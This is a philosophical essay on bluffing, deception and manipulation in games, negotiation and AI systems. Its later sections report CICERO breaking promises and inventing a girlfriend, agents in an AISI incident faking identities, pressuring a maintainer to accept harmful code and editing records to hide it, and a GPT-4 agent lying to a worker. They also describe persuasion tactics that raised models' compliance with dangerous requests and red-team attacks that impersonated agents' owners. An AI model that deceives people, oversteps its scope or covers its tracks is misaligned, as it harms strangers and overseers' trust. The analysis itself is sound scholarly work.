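Some tricks are hard to classify. A baseball catcher may pull his glove towards the strike zone as he catches the ball, so that a pitch outside it looks like a strike. There may be no rule against this, and the batter might expect it. But the catcher is trying to fool the umpire, who isn't competing with him and whose job is to apply the rules correctly. The players' agreement to deceive one another doesn't obviously extend to the umpire.

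### Business as a game

Albert Carr extended the comparison with poker to business in his 1968 article "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?". He argues, in passages collected in Lee's *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, that business "has the impersonal character of a game" and therefore has its own ethics. Nobody thinks less of poker for rewarding cunning and concealment, and Carr thinks the same should be true of business. Sherwood, in *A Lie Is a Lie*, takes him to mean that managers have no moral duties in business beyond obeying the law.

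Thomas Carson reached a similar conclusion about some bluffs without claiming that business has a separate ethics. In *Second Thoughts About Bluffing*, Carson (1993) considers a seller who says that $90,000 is the lowest price she will take for her house, when she would accept $80,000. This is a lie by dictionary definitions, but Carson argues that it typically isn't one, because lying requires a speaker to guarantee that what she says is true. When two hardened negotiators routinely misstate their limits, and each knows that the other knows this, neither guarantees that the limits they state are true.

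But Carson doesn't think that everyone who negotiates has consented to being lied to. He gives the example of a naive teenager buying a used car, and says that he himself hasn't consented either. The first premise of the consent argument therefore fails for some buyers.

Sherwood thinks it fails much more widely. In his main example, Zach's boss has told him to sell a new pharmaceutical packaging machine at almost any price. Zach tells a regular customer, Abe, that other buyers are interested and that his boss will never allow a discount. Both statements are false, and Abe settles for 20% off. The table shows how the four premises apply to this sale, to a poker game among friends, and to a tourist bazaar, where Sherwood grants that the claim of consent has some substance.

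| Premise | Poker among friends | Tourist bazaar | Zach and Abe |
|---|---|---|---|
| They know the rules | Yes | Usually | Abe may expect the truth |
| The rules allow the move | Yes | By custom | The law probably does, but they agreed on no other rules |
| They could decline | Yes | Yes, for souvenirs | Abe's job may require him to negotiate |
| The stakes stay within the game | Mostly | Mostly | No, since patients and taxpayers may pay more for medicines |

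Evidence that people tolerate or tell such lies isn't enough to defend the first premise. In a British survey that Sherwood cites, people judged lying about one's finances while negotiating for a car less wrong than almost every other lie listed. In a simulated negotiation, 55% of the business students who played a truck manufacturer lied when a supplier asked how long a contract would last, and only 2% told the truth. But people can expect a lie without agreeing to it, just as they can commute through a dangerous neighbourhood without agreeing to be mugged.

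Sherwood also argues that agreeing to allow lies would make negotiation pointless. If Zach and Abe had an understanding that Zach might lie, saying so should make no difference. Zach would then have to tell Abe that his boss won't allow a discount but that perhaps she will. Abe would learn nothing from this and might as well ask for a number.

The poker example shows a gap in this argument. Both players know that a third of the bets are bluffs, yet seeing a bet still raises the opponent's estimate that the bettor has the winning hand from 50% to 67%, because bluffing is risky. A seller's bluff is also risky. A buyer who would pay at most $85,000 for the house may believe her and leave, although both would have gained from a sale at $82,000. The buyer can therefore learn something from her claim even if he knows that sellers exaggerate.

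Strudler makes a related point with a story about a taxi driver in Madrid who said he couldn't possibly carry ten boxes. Strudler believed him, paid the fare and rented a car. He didn't realise that the refusal was the start of a negotiation, and meant that the trip would be expensive, until the driver told Strudler he couldn't be reasoned with.

Strudler considers such exaggeration a fair solution to a shared problem. Each side needs some idea of the other's limit, but whoever reveals theirs first risks being exploited. Both can protect themselves by exaggerating, so an experienced negotiator assumes the risk of being misled about prices. Strudler doesn't extend this defence to naive buyers or to lies about what is for sale. It applies better to Zach's claim that his boss won't allow a discount than to his claim that other customers are interested, because the second claim is about the market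 and not about what his firm would accept. The defence also doesn't address the patients, who assumed no risk.

Carson also argued that a negotiator may misstate her position to protect herself if the other side is clearly misstating its own and is likely to harm her by doing so. Sherwood objects that these conditions are almost never both met, because someone who recognises a lie is unlikely to be harmed by it. Carson replied that even a lie that fails to deceive people can unsettle them or make them reveal their preferences, but he conceded that the principle seldom justifies lying. It wouldn't apply to Zach, since Abe had told no lies.

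### Agents that learn the game by playing it

A program can learn to bluff without being taught, by playing poker against copies of itself. Betting with a worthless hand is profitable when the opponent folds more than half the time, so the program bluffs more often until its copies start to call. Neither copy can knowingly agree to play or refuse. This lack of consent hardly matters during training, because the developers control both sides and nobody loses anything.

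Consent matters once the program plays someone with something at stake. If a person plays it for money, all four premises can be true of her, and the program's own lack of consent doesn't matter when she is the one being bluffed. When she bluffs the program, whoever put up its stake bears the loss, so that person's consent matters.

The premises are harder to apply when an agent negotiates for someone. Suppose a shopper is an experienced negotiator who knows that sellers exaggerate their lowest prices, but she sends an agent that learned to bargain only with truthful sellers. The agent is as gullible as Carson's teenager and believes every figure it hears. The shopper assumed the ordinary risk of meeting a bluff, but she couldn't knowingly assume the much larger risk of sending an agent that can't recognise one. On Strudler's view, whether the seller may take advantage of this would depend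 on whether it is fair to leave that risk with her, or whether the agent's maker, like Ida's employer, should have dealt with it.

The second premise raises a different problem, because an agent trained only by self-play learns the rules only through what the simulator allows and rewards. If the simulator makes hiding a card impossible, the agent never has to learn that hiding cards is forbidden. If the simulator allows it but imposes a fine, the agent learns the size of the penalty. Suppose hiding a card wins 4 extra chips on average, and one time in four a referee notices and takes away 10. The average gain is 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 chips, so the agent learns to hide cards. A person might do the same sum and still refuse, because she understands the fine as a punishment for cheating. The agent distinguishes Pearson's two kinds of deception only by their payoffs.

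Language models are different because they can read and explain a rule, but this doesn't guarantee they will follow it. In the sustainability game described earlier, agents' declarations often didn't match their next action, even when the rules didn't permit lying.

It is also uncertain whether a self-taught bluffer deceives anyone. It can satisfy Ward and colleagues' definition, which depends only on behaviour. Berger's stricter definition of strategic deception requires the deceiver to have something that functions as a desire for the other to hold a false belief, and something that functions as a belief that its behaviour will bring this about. He thinks even a thermostat has very simple beliefs and desires in this functional sense. But a poker program may need only a rule for when to bet, and if nothing inside it represents what its opponent believes, its bluffs are not strategic deception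 under Berger's definition.

Developers could try to prevent deception during training. Sahbane and colleagues tested two methods in very simple games. One kept the agent from influencing the other player's decision during training, and the other, called shielding, rejected any policy that met Ward and colleagues' definition of deception. Both produced an honest player in the war game. In a second game, the agent could earn reward only by helping the other player guess a number, or sometimes by misleading it. The agent trained without influence learned nothing, while the shielded agent learned to report the number truthfully.

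In poker, a shield that rejected every policy of feigning a winning hand would stop the agent from bluffing. Once its opponents noticed that it never bluffed, they would fold to all its bets, and it would earn 50 chips per 100 deals instead of 75. A developer who wanted the agent to bluff at poker but not when selling a packaging machine would have to specify for the shield which of the two the agent was doing.

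## Deception that goes beyond the agreed rules

Broken promises are as ordinary in the board game Diplomacy as bluffs are in poker. Seven players each run a European power on the eve of the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs and then submit their orders simultaneously. Units rarely get far without support from another player's units, so everyone needs allies, but a player wins outright only by taking 18 centres alone. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes all agreements as non-binding and warns that players may be dishonest or may change their plans.

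In 2022, Meta entered an AI system called CICERO in an online Diplomacy league. It scored far better than its opponents, and its makers said it had played honestly. Other researchers then read the transcripts and concluded that it had lied.

### How CICERO chose what to say

CICERO combined a planner with a language model trained on messages from about 40,000 online games. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how it produced a message:

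1. The planner predicts what the other players will do, given the board and the conversations so far, and picks CICERO's best move.
2. From the moves that the recipient might plausibly make, it picks the one that would help CICERO most.
3. The language model writes a message that fits this pair of moves.
4. Filters reject messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or would leave CICERO worse off.
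5. CICERO plans again after every message it sends or receives. At the end of the turn, it plays its latest plan.

In the third step, the model had to learn which messages go with which plans. The moves people made were an unreliable guide, because someone who promises not to attack Belgium may attack it anyway. The team therefore removed the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest, based on an estimate of how likely the player was to receive a complaint afterwards, such as "you lied to me last turn". They then trained a second model on the remaining turns to infer the plan each message implied. This model would tend to label a false promise about Belgium with a plan to leave Belgium alone, so CICERO was less likely to learn to make that promise while planning an attack.

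The filter that protected CICERO's interests could reject even honest messages. If CICERO planned to attack England, the filter would reject a message announcing the attack because it would let England defend itself. Like the drug company's investigator, CICERO could leave out information that hurt its case.

It played 40 games against 82 people between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game.

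### The dispute about its honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made CICERO "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Meta AI advertised CICERO's "use of honesty" on the project's web page, and The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* said that it "always plays straight".

Park, Goldstein and colleagues disagreed in a 2023 survey called *AI Deception*, the same title that Chen and colleagues later used. They gave these examples:

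- Playing France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported back to Germany that they were ready to attack.
- Again as France, it agreed with England to keep troops out of an area between them, but soon suggested to Germany that they attack England.
- Playing Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When Russia asked why, CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to attack first.
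- After a technical fault had kept it offline for ten minutes, it told another player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

The team explained such examples by saying that CICERO sometimes changed its plans. In a question session on Reddit, where the team wrote as MetaAI_Official, one member said that CICERO "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". Another, Andrew Goff, said that it meant its messages when it sent them and changed its plan afterwards.

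This could explain the broken agreement with Russia. Park and colleagues argue that it can't explain the North Sea case, because CICERO promised to defend England only after planning the invasion with Germany. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a later essay, points out that CICERO could in principle have decided to defend England before writing to England, then changed back before writing to Germany. The essay rejects this reading as absurd and judges CICERO by how its messages and moves affected other players. Readers can't tell from the messages alone what CICERO was planning when it wrote each one.

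Even if every message was sincere, that may not have helped England much. CICERO sent and received an average of 292 messages a game, or about 18 in each negotiation period if the game ran its full length. Each message triggered a new plan. If every new plan had a 5% chance of dropping an earlier promise, a promise made with ten messages still to come would survive only about 60% of the time. England would need to know how often promises survived before deciding how far to rely on one.

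A person who changes her mind can warn whoever was relying on her, but according to the essay, CICERO never gave such a warning. The filter that protected its interests may explain why, since telling England the promise no longer held would have revealed the attack. CICERO's design therefore let it make a sincere promise but probably stopped it from sending many of the corrections that mattered.

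Park and colleagues count a commitment as honest only if it is sincere when made and kept afterwards. The essay objects that the second requirement is too strict. For example, someone may sincerely agree to share a flat and then back out because of a job offer in another town. She has broken the agreement, but she wasn't lying when she made it, and she can still promptly tell the other person that she is backing out.

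CICERO's excuse about a girlfriend is harder to explain as a change of plan. Its plans covered only moves on the board, so checking its messages against them could not make it truthful about anything else. It may just have imitated what people write when they return late. In *AI Deception*, Chen and colleagues distinguish deception from hallucination, in which a model produces false or unsupported content without gaining from the listener's response. Park and colleagues suggest that CICERO could have gained trust by seeming human. But they define deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs", and one excuse is weak evidence that CICERO did this systematically.

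### How often CICERO broke its word

A few striking examples can't show how honest CICERO was overall. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran 24 new games, each with two to four people and CICERO playing the remaining powers. This time, the players knew a machine was taking part. They entered their planned moves before each round of negotiations, and they marked their own lies and any messages they suspected were lies.

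The researchers also wrote a program to extract promised and suggested moves from the messages. It counted a commitment as broken if the sender didn't make the promised move, and persuasion as successful if the recipient made a suggested move that wasn't in their original plan.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments, per message | Successful persuasion, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
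| CICERO to a person | 6,960 | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| A person to CICERO | 5,151 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| A person to a person | 2,276 | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 0.57% | 7.0% |

By this measure, CICERO broke its word to people about half as often as people broke theirs to one another. The rates are rough, because only about half of the broken commitments the detection program flagged were real, and it missed nearly three in ten of the real ones. It also couldn't detect a false offer of alliance that didn't mention a specific move.

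People nevertheless suspected CICERO more, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. These suspicions are poor evidence of lying, since players correctly identified only five lies in all the messages they received from one another.

CICERO won 20 of the 24 games, but deception may not explain much of its success. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between copies of CICERO, in which some copies could send messages and others couldn't. Being able to discuss moves added only about 0.2 supply centres compared with sending random messages, and that difference could be due to chance. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Talk may matter more against people. Park and colleagues say that deception helped CICERO win the North Sea game, where it finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

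### The game's rules and the makers' promise

Defenders of CICERO often judge it by the rules of Diplomacy, which set what players may do to one another, while critics often judge it by what its makers told the public about how it plays. CICERO could tell some lies and still be "largely honest", but Park and colleagues quote a stronger claim, that it would "never intentionally backstab", which a single clear case would disprove.

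| CICERO's conduct | Diplomacy's rules | "Largely honest" | "Never intentionally backstab" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promising to defend England while arranging an attack | Allowed | Consistent if rare | False, unless the plan changed between messages |
| Breaking the agreement with Russia | Allowed | Consistent if rare | Consistent if the plan changed after the agreement |
| Inventing a girlfriend | Players may discuss anything | Consistent if rare | Doesn't apply, since no attack was involved |

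The game's rules allow lying, so England has no more grounds for complaint than a poker player who folds to a bluff. *We need to talk about Cicero* calls lying in such a game "at worst banal" and mainly criticizes how CICERO's makers described the system. They published their claims after the games, so the claims can't have misled the players CICERO betrayed, but they may have misled readers who wanted to know whether developers can make an AI system honest. The case matters to Park and colleagues for the same reason, and they take it as evidence that a system can learn to deceive despite its makers' efforts. AlphaStar, a program that plays the war game StarCraft II, fooled opponents by sending forces to places it didn't intend to attack, but its case involves no comparable promise.

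A public promise could affect later games, though. A player who had read that CICERO never betrays its allies might leave a border undefended, and CICERO's makers would then be partly responsible for her mistake. She might also exploit the promise by attacking CICERO while allied with it, expecting that it would never attack her.

Diplomacy has no rule against lying, so CICERO's games can't show whether such a rule would have made it lie less. The sustainability game described earlier did vary this rule. Banning lies made agents' declarations more reliable, but still far from fully reliable.

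### Bargaining for someone else

Before CICERO, Meta trained an agent to negotiate with people over how to divide a set of items. Park and colleagues recount that it learned to feign interest in items it wasn't trying to get, so that it could later give them up and appear to compromise.

Suppose two people send agents to divide a desk, a lamp and a rug. The table shows what each item is worth to them.

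| | Desk | Lamp | Rug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben | 5 | 2 | 3 |

If both agents are open about this, they might agree that Alice gets the desk and Ben gets the rest, which gives her 8 and him 5. But if Alice's agent first insists on the desk and the rug, then gives up the rug in return for the lamp, Alice gets 10 and Ben gets 3. Ben's agent may even treat the rug as a concession.

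Strudler's defence of exaggerated prices might cover this trick, because the false claim is about what one side wants, not what the items are like. If Ben knows that negotiators behave this way, he has taken the risk that his agent will fall for it. But Alice may not have agreed to the trick either. If Ben is her brother, she might much prefer an honest 8 to a 10 that he resents once he finds out.

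A human negotiator can ask Alice how hard to bargain, but a trained agent may learn to deceive before it has a client. Meta's researchers reported that their agents had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design", so nobody had decided that misleading people was acceptable. Ben's knowledge of how people bargain might justify some deception towards him, but it can't show that Alice authorised it.

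### Not knowing that the other player is a machine

The people who played against CICERO in 2022 had agreed to a game that allowed lying, but nobody told them which games included a machine. The website said only that it took part in AI research and that some kinds of game let people play against AI agents. Brown and colleagues wanted to see whether CICERO could pass as human, and they feared that players who knew about it would treat it differently. In an earlier experiment without messages, several players had tried to identify the machine so they could attack it.

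The 2024 games suggest that players behave differently when they know about CICERO. They marked 273 of their messages to CICERO as lies (about 5%), compared with 45 of their messages to other people (about 2%). By withholding that information in 2022, the team therefore took away a choice that some players would probably have used against CICERO.

Diplomacy players know that every opponent is trying to sway them, so CICERO's influence wasn't hidden in the ordinary sense. But the players mistook CICERO for a human, and its excuse about a girlfriend reinforced that mistake. The excuse seems harder to defend than the North Sea plot, even though it probably did the other player less harm. Players expect lies about troop movements, but in 2022 few would have expected a machine to invent a private life.

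After the experiment, the team told the players about CICERO and asked permission to publish their conversations. The players could still refuse publication, but it was too late to decline to play. The stakes were at least low, since the games took no more than about two hours and losing had no consequences outside the game.

A 2025 experiment on Reddit is harder to defend. Researchers had bots argue with members of a forum whose rules banned AI-generated comments. The software developer Simon Willison describes one bot inventing biographical details about half a dozen nonexistent people to win an argument. The researchers apologised for breaking the rule but defended the study, saying the topic's importance justified it. In Pearson's terms, this was definitional deception, because the bots only seemed to be taking part in the discussion that members had joined. Members could expect bad arguments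 and perhaps some exaggeration, but the rule gave them a specific reason to believe the stories came from people.

### People who never joined the game

Park and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA. It got a worker to solve the puzzle by pretending to be a human with impaired vision. The worker had taken on a small job and had not agreed to play a game, so the testers' permission could not make lying to the worker acceptable.

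The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described a more serious case in its *Incident Report* (2026), published in August. AISI tests how well AI agents can carry out cyberattacks by having them break into simulated networks. In one set of tests, it gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse. It reported that agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of a single sustained effort by one agent, so the total is weak evidence of how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere.

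In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI has found no evidence that this caused real-world harm.

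None of the four premises of consent holds for the maintainer:

- He or she didn't know that a test was taking place.
- The agents' activity broke the terms of service of GitHub, the platform that hosted the project.
- The maintainer could reject the code but had no chance to decline to be part of the test.
- If the attempt had succeeded, the harm could have reached anyone who used the software.

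AISI could allow the agents to attack its own simulated network, much as poker players can allow one another to bluff. It had no authority to allow them to deceive a stranger, and it says it never told them to. But it hadn't told them to avoid deceiving people either, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. The missing instruction helps explain what happened, but it didn't give the agents permission.

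In several runs, a setup mistake led the agent to believe it could complete the task only by going beyond its intended scope. This is only part of the explanation, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed.

The agent's intent is also uncertain. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed the scenario was fictional. If it thought the maintainer was a character in a simulation, it may not have intended to deceive a real person, but it would still have been trying to make that character believe that several independent people wanted the code approved. This would be attempted manipulation under the trickery account, and could be under the pressure account too, regardless of the false identities.

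How developers try to prevent a repeat could depend on what the agent believed. If an agent thinks everything is a simulation, it needs a way to recognise real people, but if it knows they are real, it needs a reason to leave them alone. For its own tests, AISI plans to restrict internet access and monitor agents, on the principle that containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

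## Whether artificial agents can be manipulated

In the AISI tests, an AI agent pressured a person, but the pressure can also go the other way. Suppose Marta runs a café and uses a language-model agent to buy her coffee. A salesman falsely tells the agent that Marta has already approved a one-year contract and that the offer ends tonight, and the agent signs.

Whether the salesman manipulated the agent is a separate question from whether he wronged anybody. Someone who feeds a worthless metal disc into a vending machine wrongs its owner, but hardly anyone would say he manipulated the machine, except in the neutral sense in which a pilot manipulates a plane's controls.

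### What a target of manipulation needs

A short argument suggests that nobody can manipulate most machines in the ethical sense:

1. Manipulating a target means leading it to fall short of some standard for believing, wanting, feeling or choosing well.
2. These standards apply only to something that has beliefs or desires, or acts for reasons.
3. So nobody can manipulate a thing that has none of these.

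The first premise follows from the trickery account and from the accounts based on reasons or mistakes. The pressure account leads to a similar conclusion, because pressure works by making the target worse off if it refuses, which is possible only if the target has something to lose.

A thermostat is a test case for the second premise. A tenant whose landlord has locked the thermostat at 18 degrees can still turn on the heating by laying a bag of ice on the sensor. Berger holds that thermostats can have very simple beliefs, and requires only such a belief in the target of strategic deception, so that the definition can cover AI systems that deceive one another. By that definition, the tenant seems to deceive the thermostat, because she deliberately makes it register a cold room while knowing that the room is warm.

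But it is hard to say what mistake the thermostat makes. Its state is wrong if it means "the room is cold" but right if it means "the sensor is cold", and nothing the thermostat does could settle which it means. Cohen's idea that manipulating a person is operating them like a mechanism also excludes this case, because a thermostat literally is a mechanism.

A naive learner can make a more definite mistake. The partner that learned to cooperate for 0.10 points a round did badly by its own training reward, and its regret measures how badly. This may count as manipulation on an account based on induced mistakes, but not on Renzo's. Renzo thinks manipulators exploit the target's capacity to act on reasons, and a rule that follows the slope of its payoff has no such capacity.

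Marta's agent can do more. When the salesman claims that the offer ends tonight, it can ask for proof, look up last month's prices, and explain why it isn't convinced. It can do these things well or badly, so the salesman can try to make it do them badly. A sceptic will reply that we can also judge a printed page by the standards of good argument, yet nobody can manipulate a page. Whether the agent differs from the page depends on whether it believes or intends anything.

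### Beliefs and intentions in language models

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the boldest view, that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". They start from everyday observations, such as that it answers questions, and infer mental states from them. They argue that answering a question takes knowledge, and that knowing something involves believing it. They reject the reply that ChatGPT is "just" a word predictor, and they don't think its errors show that it lacks the abilities it sometimes uses badly.

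Their opponents question the first step. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that an output has literal meaning only if it is produced with certain intentions, which language models can't plausibly have. If so, the agent's "I accept" is no more an acceptance than the same letters formed by spilt coffee beans. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that the outputs do have meaning, but criticizes Cappelen and Dever for leaving open what a chatbot's communicative intentions could be.

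Interpretationism sets a less demanding standard for belief. As Lederman and Mahowald define it, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. On this view, very simple creatures could have them, with or without consciousness. In 2025, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman wrote an "interpretationist guide" to what ChatGPT wants.

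On this view, we can tell whether the salesman gave Marta's agent a false belief by watching what the agent does next. If it stops looking for other suppliers, sets money aside for the contract and tells Marta that it has ordered the coffee she approved, then a belief that Marta approved explains much of its behavior. If it asks her an hour later whether she would like to consider a contract, such a belief doesn't explain what it is doing.

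Language models often fail in this way. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that their beliefs depend much more on context than those of people or animals, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. The agent may have taken the salesman's message as the opening of a scene in which Marta has approved the contract. It would then have no false belief, like an actor following a script, though it would be spending real money. It is also unclear what "playing a part" means here. Dung and Thormann (2026) complain that researchers use role-play terms in many different and possibly contradictory ways.

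Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet key conditions of the main theories of representation, but find the evidence about their dispositions to act inconclusive. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) finds that many theories allow language agents, which store their plans and memories as text, to have beliefs and desires. Some philosophers, for example, hold that thinking takes place in an inner language, which for a language agent is English. The main exception is psychofunctionalism, which defines belief by the role it plays in the best scientific theory of human thinking. A language agent may be built too differently from a human to have beliefs in this sense.

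The case for attributing beliefs is therefore stronger for an agent with lasting records than for a chatbot answering a single question. If Marta's agent writes "Marta approved the contract" in its memory and consults the entry for months, the salesman has given it something that works very much like a false belief. That seems enough for the trickery account, which doesn't depend on what having the belief feels like.

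### Persuasion techniques that also work on models

Persuasion tactics aimed at people can also work on software, which suggests that manipulation may not need something like a human mind to work on. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested seven principles of persuasion on GPT-4o mini, all described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author. The model received requests that it was supposed to refuse, some harmless and some not. Each request came in two versions, one that used a principle and a control that didn't. Across 28,000 conversations, the model complied with 33.3% of the control requests and 72.0% of the persuasive ones.

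The team now calls that study preliminary. Their *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026) tested three models that reason before they answer (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) and used only requests for dangerous information. In 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The table gives the averages for the three models.

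| Principle | What the persuasive version adds | Control | Persuasion | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The model has already granted an easier request | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity | The person asking has a close tie to the listener | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | Others commonly do the same | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | The person asking is an eminent expert | 25% | 35% | 10 |
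| Scarcity | Time is running out | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | The person asking has gone to some trouble for the listener | 24% | 31% | 7 |

All 21 combinations of model and principle showed a rise, 19 of them statistically significant. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the results as a ranking, because the effects depended heavily on how they worded each principle. The smaller overall rise doesn't prove that reasoning protects a model, since the earlier study used a different model and included an easier request.

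Some of the increases in compliance are not evidence of bad judgement. An expert is more likely than a stranger to have a proper use for dangerous information, and what others commonly do may be some evidence, though weak, of what is acceptable. Commitment may have a large effect because the earlier answer stays in the conversation, and a system trained to continue text may continue the pattern. Praise is a cleaner test because it gives a model no reason to reveal anything dangerous, yet it still raised compliance by 7 points.

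The models sometimes detected the persuasion tactic. In one case, a model wrote in its reasoning that the user was trying to "butter me up". Meincke and colleagues compare this with people, who become harder to persuade once they recognise a tactic. They don't report how often the models that detected a tactic still complied.

The researchers call the models' behaviour "parahuman" and suggest two causes. Training texts are full of people who defer to experts and return favours, and the human raters who help train models tend to reward polite, cooperative answers. Neither cause requires a model to enjoy praise or feel indebted. The experiments show that the same tactics influence people and models in the same direction, but not whether the process is similar.

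### Manipulation or a software fault

Outside such controlled tests, an agent may deal with many people over several days and do real damage. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents that ran on Claude Opus or Kimi K2.5. The agents had their own email accounts, lasting memory, and control of the computers they ran on. Each had an owner, and the study called anyone else without administrative authority a "non-owner".

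The researchers describe eleven failures. Agents obeyed non-owners, disclosed sensitive information and were vulnerable to people who impersonated their owners. One agent had no tool for deleting emails, so when somebody framed a dispute as a matter of confidentiality, it disabled its email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. Another agent rejected a social engineering attempt. The team was looking for weaknesses, and one success was enough to prove that a weakness existed, so the cases don't show how common such failures are.

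Shapira and colleagues use words like "believed" and "refused" only as shorthand for what an agent did. An engineer could describe each of these cases as a software fault. If a program accepts anyone who displays its owner's name, the remedy is to check the account behind the name, and we can explain the failure without mentioning manipulation. The agent that disabled its email program is harder to describe this way, because it had to weigh a claim about confidentiality against the damage that disabling the program would do, and it weighed them badly.

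One possible way to tell manipulation from exploiting a fault is to reword the message. If a salesman's lie works however it is worded, it presumably works through its meaning. Some attacks on language models use a particular string of characters and stop working if any of it changes, which looks more like exploiting a fault. But people also respond differently to "90% survive" and "10% die", and exploiting that may well be manipulation, so sensitivity to wording can't show that a failure is only a fault.

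It may help to ask whether the message gives the agent anything to assess. Marta's agent could check whether she had approved the contract, but it couldn't assess a string of nonsense, which acts more like a drug in someone's coffee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that philosophers who write about free will call such interventions manipulation, but they mean the wholesale reprogramming of a mind by, say, a neurosurgeon, not flattery or guilt trips.

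With people, persuasion is easy to distinguish from reprogramming, because nobody can rewrite another person's mind in one conversation. But the agents in *Agents of Chaos* could edit their own operating instructions, and conversations could prompt them to do so. If the salesman talked Marta's agent into adding "always prefer this supplier" to its instructions, he would have reprogrammed it by persuasion.

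A weakness can be both a fault and an opportunity for manipulation. The agent's maker should repair it, but that doesn't change what the salesman did.

### Whether manipulation can wrong an AI system

Marta's case is a poor test of whether the agent itself can be wronged, because Marta suffered a loss. In a better test, only the agent could have a complaint. Suppose Helen tells her writing assistant that her essay is due in an hour, though it is due next week, because she finds that this gets her better drafts. She likes the results, and no one else is affected. The table lists what would have to be true of the assistant for her lie to wrong it.

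| What makes manipulation wrong | What the assistant would need |
|---|---|
| It harms the target | A welfare of its own |
| It undermines the target's autonomy | A claim to govern its own choices |
| It treats a person as a thing | The moral standing of a person |
| It induces a mistake | The ability to make mistakes, and some way for them to matter morally for its own sake |
| It infringes some other right | Rights |

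Harm is the most obvious explanation of why manipulation is wrong, though few philosophers think it is the only one, because manipulating people for their own good can also seem wrong. If people's lives go well when their desires are satisfied, then a system with desires could have a welfare. But many people think that nothing can be good or bad for a being without consciousness, and the arguments that artificial systems have beliefs don't cover consciousness. Lederman and Mahowald make no claims about it, and Cappelen and Dever leave it aside. Even if a writing assistant can be harmed, Helen's lie probably doesn't harm it, since writing a better draft hardly seems a setback for it.

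According to the autonomy theory, manipulation interferes with the target's control over her own decisions. Sarah Buss objected in 2005 that manipulators usually depend on their targets to make choices, so they don't take away the power to choose. She also denied that an autonomous person would always reject being manipulated. Courtship, for instance, involves a good deal of manipulative behaviour, and people value it. Defenders of the theory can reply that someone with false beliefs is less able to achieve her chosen ends, even if she still makes choices.

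That reply works better for Marta than for Helen's assistant. Marta chose her goals, whereas the assistant got its goals from the company that trained it and from Helen's instructions. Training also works largely by rewarding some responses over others, without giving the system reasons. If such influence violated an AI system's autonomy, the developers would have violated it long before Helen did. And if the system had no autonomy until training gave it some, we would still need to know why Helen is entitled to set its tasks but not to use a false deadline when she does.

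Claudia Mills describes a manipulator as someone who treats reasons as "causal levers", choosing them because they work rather than because they are good. This fits Helen exactly. But the idea gets its moral force from Immanuel Kant's principle that we shouldn't treat persons as mere means, and if the assistant is a thing, Helen can't be blamed for treating it as one. Meincke and colleagues suggest that well-meaning users might get better results by encouraging models as a thoughtful manager would, though between colleagues it matters whether the encouragement is sincere.

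Massimo Renzo makes the Kantian idea more exact by arguing that a manipulator takes over the target's ability to act on reasons and uses it for the manipulator's own ends. Helen seems to do this to the assistant, if it can act on reasons at all. But Renzo also objects to manipulating people for their own good, because it fails to treat them as free to choose whether and how to pursue their own ends. People don't normally treat a writing assistant as free in that sense, so even an assistant with beliefs and desires might lack the freedom his theory protects.

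Noggle's theory is easier to extend to machines. He argues in his 2025 book that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. The assistant can be mistaken about a deadline even if it has no moral standing. But a mistake isn't always bad for whoever makes it. When a calculator gives the wrong answer, the person who relies on it suffers. Cohen doubts that mistakes have the right kind of badness to explain why manipulation is wrong, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people often experience manipulation as a violation. Showing that Helen caused the assistant's mistake therefore doesn't settle whether she wronged anyone.

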